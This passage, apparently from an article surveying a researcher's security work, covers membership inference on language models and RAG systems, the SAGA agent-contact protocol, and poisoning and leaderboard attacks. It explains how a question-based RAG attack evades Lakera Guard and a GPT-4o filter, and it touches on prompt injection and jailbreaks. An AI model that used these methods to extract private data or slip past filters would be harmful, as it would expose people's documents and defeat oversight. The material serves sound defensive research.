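| Web pages | 0.525 | 0.516 | 0.539 | 0.574 |
| Medical papers | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.780 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.501 | 0.527 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

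On medical papers and GitHub, counting words works about as well as attacking the model. An AUC of 0.8 on the low-overlap split is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized its training data. Meeus and colleagues recommend the standard split without GitHub, where they found that neither the older attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing against Pythia-6.9B.

Even the standard split may be slightly biased. *CheckMIABench* points out that removing non-members that resemble the training data changes only one of the two groups. It is better to remove duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it, but this has to happen before training.

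The best-known of the newer attacks is CAMIA, which Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) described in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* and presented at EMNLP 2025. The five original attacks reduce each text to one or two averages, whereas CAMIA tracks the loss from token to token and combines several signals, such as how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how repetitive the text is. The attack is based on the idea that a model's predictions improve faster over the course of a text it was trained on.

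In one comparison on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, CAMIA caught 23.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the loss attack caught 6.7%. The loss attack's result is suspiciously high, since it should catch only about 1% on data where it is near-random. Chang and colleagues probably used a low-overlap split. CAMIA may still improve on the loss attack, but it could be partly detecting unusual text rather than membership.

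The same caution applies to work from 2026. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* uses the low-overlap split. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* apparently does too, since the plain loss attack scores 0.62 to 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.84 to 0.88 on GitHub. *PDR* seems to use the standard split, because three older attacks average between 0.47 and 0.53 on every source except GitHub, where they reach about 0.7.

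*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.600 for its new attack. The attack identifies 16.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, only 1.2 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The average includes GitHub, so it is weak evidence of how the attack performs on ordinary prose. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built to control for differences other than membership, includes CAMIA and DC-PDD and covers models with up to 32 billion parameters.

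### What counts as a member

The usual definition of membership may also be wrong for language models. If a company's internal memo contains "Product launch in Q2, 2025", a model that outputs a paraphrase leaks the secret as much as one that outputs the exact words. Duan and colleagues slightly edited members to test how the attacks handle such near-copies.

First they replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens in member texts with random ones. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged none of the edited members, even those with a single changed token. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the loss is an average over the whole text. The reference attack flagged less than 1% of the texts with one changed token.

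They also replaced 5% of the tokens with plausible substitutes that kept most of the meaning. At the same threshold, the reference attack flagged 8.2% of these texts on Wikipedia and 4.0% on preprints. On both, it flagged these near-copies of members less often than texts the model had never trained on. Someone who tests a slightly different copy of a document could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had not trained on the original.

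Duan and colleagues suggested counting a text as a member if it is close enough to something in the training data, but "close enough" is hard to define. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) examined the common rule that a text is a member if it shares a sequence of at least *n* tokens with the training data.

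Researchers trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them. Some of those had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the share to about 1%.

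A stricter rule does not fully solve the problem, because someone can deliberately get around it. Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that shared no sequence of *n* tokens with a chosen text but still taught a model to reproduce that text. A developer could therefore release a model that reproduces a text and truthfully say that, under this definition, the text was not in the training data.

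## Work at Northeastern since 2024: document databases, AI agents and model leaderboards

At Northeastern, Suri works in Alina Oprea's group at the NDS2 lab. His regular co-authors on privacy attacks are Ali Naseh, Yuefeng Peng and Amir Houmansadr of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Harsh Chaudhari of Northeastern. His work with Georgios Syros and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, both at Northeastern, has been mainly on defences.

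During his doctorate, Suri mostly studied what a trained model reveals about its training data. His Northeastern papers are more about what people build around models: the databases that models draw on, the other agents they interact with and the public leaderboards that rank them. He has remained interested in the older subject. In February 2025 he gave a seminar talk on auditing models with white-box and black-box access, and in April 2026 his website still listed distribution inference among his interests.

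### Is a document in the database?

A company can have a chatbot answer from its own manuals without training a model on them by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keeps the documents in a database. When a user asks a question, a search program called a retriever finds the few documents most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. RAG doesn't change the model's parameters, so the documents can't leak through them, but they can leak through the model's answers.

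*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a given document is in such a database. Naseh, Peng and Suri contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the security conference CCS. As in ordinary membership inference, the attacker already has a copy of the document. A text in a language model's training data is one among billions and, as Duan and colleagues had found, usually leaves very little trace, whereas a RAG system gives the model the whole document just before it answers. But the attacker sees only the answer, without any probabilities, so attacks that use the loss are impossible.

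The simplest earlier attack pasted in the document and asked the system whether it was part of its context. Another, MBA, hides some of the document's words and asks the system to fill them in. Few ordinary users send such requests, so a filter can block them. Naseh and colleagues instead ask normal-looking questions that the document answers:

1. The attacker has a language model write a one-sentence description of the document and 30 yes/no questions about its details.
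2. A second model reads the document and answers the questions. These answers serve as the key.
3. The attacker sends the RAG system each question, with the description in front so that the retriever finds the right document.
4. The attacker scores the replies against the key and flags the document as a member if the score is above a threshold, which the attacker sets using documents known not to be in the database.

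For a paper on a sensor for ball-shaped robots, one question was whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. A correct answer to one question says little, because a guess is right half the time and the model may know the answer anyway. Over 30 questions, though, a system that has the document should do much better than one that doesn't. It should also reply "I don't know" less often, so the score penalises that reply:

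score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) / number of questions.

If λ is 0.5, a system that answers 26 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to two others gets a score of (26 − 1)/30 ≈ 0.83. A system with 11 correct answers and 12 "I don't know" responses gets (11 − 6)/30 ≈ 0.17.

The tests used three public collections of scientific and medical documents: NFCorpus (about 3,500 documents), SCIDOCS (23,000) and TREC-COVID (116,000). Naseh and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each, which avoids the differences in date that had spoiled earlier tests on language models. Four fairly small models wrote the answers, using the retriever's three highest-ranked documents. GPT-4o paraphrased the attacker's query before each search, as some real systems do to clean up unclear questions.

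The attack's AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, while no older attack exceeded 0.909. The table shows the share of members correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 1%, first by the new attack and then by MBA, the best older attack.

| Model writing the answers | NFCorpus | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.7% / 26.5% | 51.9% / 29.0% | 88.7% / 58.8% |
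| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 50.7% / 37.0% | 29.2% / 47.8% | 67.2% / 79.8% |
| Command-R (7 billion) | 83.3% / 14.3% | 29.7% / 24.3% | 90.9% / 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 61.6% / 15.7% | 25.9% / 25.4% | 76.0% / 39.6% |

Averaged over the twelve combinations, the new attack identified 62% of members, while MBA identified 37%. The improvement is clear but smaller than the doubling reported in the abstract.

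MBA performed best in two cases, both with Llama. Llama could answer most of the questions without any document, so non-members also got high scores. It answered 23 of the 30 questions about one non-member correctly this way. Naseh and colleagues suspect that Llama was trained on these papers or similar ones, and they advise anyone running a RAG system to check whether the database improves the answers.

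A company's internal memos are less likely to be in a model's training data, so the attack might work better on them. But company databases often contain several drafts of the same document, which would make it harder to tell whether a particular draft is in the database. Naseh and colleagues removed near-copies of the test non-members from the databases, but non-members that resembled a stored document still tended to score higher.

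Without the paraphrasing step, in tests with Llama, MBA caught between 75% and 99% of members at the same false-positive rate, while the new attack caught between 33% and 78%. The new attack's advantage is therefore mostly that it still works after paraphrasing and filtering.

Naseh and colleagues tested a commercial filter, Lakera Guard, and a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to spot attempts to probe the system. Lakera flagged 97% of MBA's queries and GPT-4o flagged 93%, but they flagged only 5% and 1% of the new attack's queries. Lakera flagged ordinary questions from a medical chatbot more often, at 13%, so using it to block the new attack would also block many real patients. The claim that simple filters defeat all the older attacks is too strong, because both filters missed many queries from S²MIA, an older attack that sends half of the document and checks how closely the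 reply resembles the original. Lakera caught only 7% of these queries and GPT-4o caught 63%, though S²MIA was also a much weaker attack.

Both filters checked each query separately. Thirty questions that open with the same description would stand out in a record of each user's queries. In *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, Choi, Park and colleagues propose another kind of detector, based on the tendency of attack queries to closely match just one document in the database. The interrogation questions also target a single document, so such a detector could plausibly catch them.

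Naseh and colleagues are pessimistic about defences. The operator could make the system give worse answers when it has the relevant document, but that would defeat the purpose of the database. The attack costs only about 1.7 cents per document at January 2025 prices, and in the tests with Llama, five questions were enough for a higher AUC than the older attacks achieved. It works less well when the retriever supplies more documents per question. It is also unsuitable for generic texts and texts of two or three lines, which don't contain enough detail for 30 distinctive questions.

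### Controlling which agents can make contact

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, often with tools such as email. Agents also deal with each other. For example, Alice's calendar agent might contact Bob's to arrange a meeting. Bob needs a way to decide whose agents can reach his and to cut off any that misbehave. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gives users this control. They argue that existing protocols, such as Google's A2A, help agents communicate but do not enforce such rules.

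In SAGA, a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents. Users can register agents after they sign up and an outside identity service confirms that they are human. For each agent, the user signs a record of its name, device, network address and public keys, and uploads a batch of one-time keys that other agents will need to contact it. Agents cannot register other agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy has the same identity and the same limits as the original.

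The user also writes a contact policy, a list of rules about which agents can contact the user's agent and how many one-time keys they can have. Bob might allow 15 keys for Alice's calendar agent, 10 for any other calendar agent at her company and 25 for any other kind of agent there. If an agent matches more than one rule, as Alice's calendar agent does, the most specific rule applies. The Provider refuses agents that match no rule, and Bob can change the policy or deactivate his agent at any time.

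Contact then works as follows:

1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to Bob's. The Provider checks Bob's policy, deducts one key from her agent's allowance and sends it that key with the address of Bob's agent.
2. Alice's agent contacts Bob's directly and presents the key. Each agent checks the other's credentials.
3. The two agents work out a shared secret by a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice's agent has a secret number *a* and a public key *g*ᵃ, while the one-time key is *g*ᵇ, for which only Bob's agent knows *b*. Both can compute *g*ᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public keys cannot feasibly do so.
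4. Bob's agent uses the shared secret to encrypt an access token, which names Alice's agent and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, her agent has to go back to the Provider for another key.

The tokens limit the damage if an attacker takes over Alice's agent. With ten requests per token, the attacker can send at most ten before returning to the Provider. But the Provider will keep issuing keys until the allowance runs out, so an allowance of 15 keys would permit 150 requests in total. To stop the attacker sooner, somebody has to notice the problem and block the agent.

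Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on a working version of SAGA. It blocked seven of them, including attempts to use an expired token, to use one issued to another agent, and to impersonate a registered agent. The eighth succeeded because the malicious agent had a valid token, which let it act until the token expired.

For the version they presented at the NDSS security conference, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026), now joined by Jacob Ginesin, also checked the protocol with ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs for analysing security protocols. They proved that an attacker who can intercept and forge messages, but cannot break the underlying cryptography, can neither read what agents send each other nor fake a registration or a contact. Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, point out that these proofs cover the messages but not the policies. The claim that agents stay within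 their allowances therefore rests on the design and the eight tests. *MAGIQ*, whose co-authors include Oprea and Nita-Rotaru but not Suri, proposes a system that also has proofs for policy enforcement and uses cryptography that should resist quantum computers.

#### What it costs to run

The main cost is the trip to the Provider, which an agent makes once per token. For *m* requests, with *Q* requests allowed per token, the added time is

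(round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds of cryptography) × *m*/*Q*, with *m*/*Q* rounded up.

A larger *Q* makes the system faster but gives a hijacked agent more time to do harm. In a test with ten requests per token, agents in Asia and Europe, and a Provider on the US West Coast, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three tasks: scheduling a meeting, filing an expense report and writing a blog post. The expense report was the quickest, at about 28 seconds, so the overhead was at most 0.6%. This was partly because the language models were slow. If they ran ten times faster, the same delay would add about 4% to the expense report.

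Syros and colleagues also estimate that a Provider divided into seven parts could serve about 270 million agents. This seems to assume that each agent needs only one new key a day, since 270 million requests over 24 hours come to about 190,000 a minute, close to the highest rate they measured. If every agent needed a new key each hour, the system could serve only about 11 million agents.

#### Trusting the Provider

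The design depends heavily on the Provider, which does not carry the agents' conversations but sees who asks to contact whom. Syros and colleagues accept that the Provider may try to learn from this information, but they assume it follows the rules and keeps its registers secure. The 2026 version runs each part of the Provider on several machines so the service keeps running if some of them crash, but this does not help if an attacker controls the Provider and makes it break the rules.

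Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) examine that case in a follow-up without Suri, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. A compromised Provider could admit users without checking that they are human, steal passwords and email addresses, hand out extra keys or quietly ignore a user's request to shut down an agent. The strongest fix that Laws and colleagues tested requires several machines to agree on every operation, and it cut the number of common requests the system could handle to roughly 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95%, and having agents send it test requests kept about 85%. These two methods detect misbehaviour, often after some harm has happened, while the strongest fix prevents it. A hybrid version uses the full protection only for the most sensitive agents.

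SAGA is also not designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text so that a model will follow them. An agent that Bob's policy allows could send his agent such a text in its first request. SAGA would help Bob trace the sender and block it, but his agent would need another defence against the message itself.

### Poisoned data, leaderboards and jailbreaks

Suri's earlier work on federated learning was about privacy, while *DROP* (2025) presents a defence against sabotage, where a participant trains on poisoned data to plant unwanted behaviour in the shared model. The defence tries to reduce the effect of the poisoned data through knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another.

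He has also worked on leaderboards for models that turn text into images. Visitors compare two images made from the same prompt and vote for the better one. The models' names are hidden to discourage people from voting for a favourite regardless of quality. An attacker who can recognise a model's images could still rig the ranking, but only by casting enough votes to move it. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), the attacker generates several images with each candidate model, converts them into lists of numbers that describe their content and style, and averages the lists for each model. The attacker then matches an anonymous image to the nearest average. This identified the right model about 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Some prompts made the models much easier to tell apart than others. In the follow-up, *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image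 Leaderboards*, Naseh and colleagues studied 22 models using more than 150,000 images.

Another of Suri's 2025 papers is about how attackers could use leaderboards to spread malicious models. He also co-wrote a paper that year on measuring the risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules.
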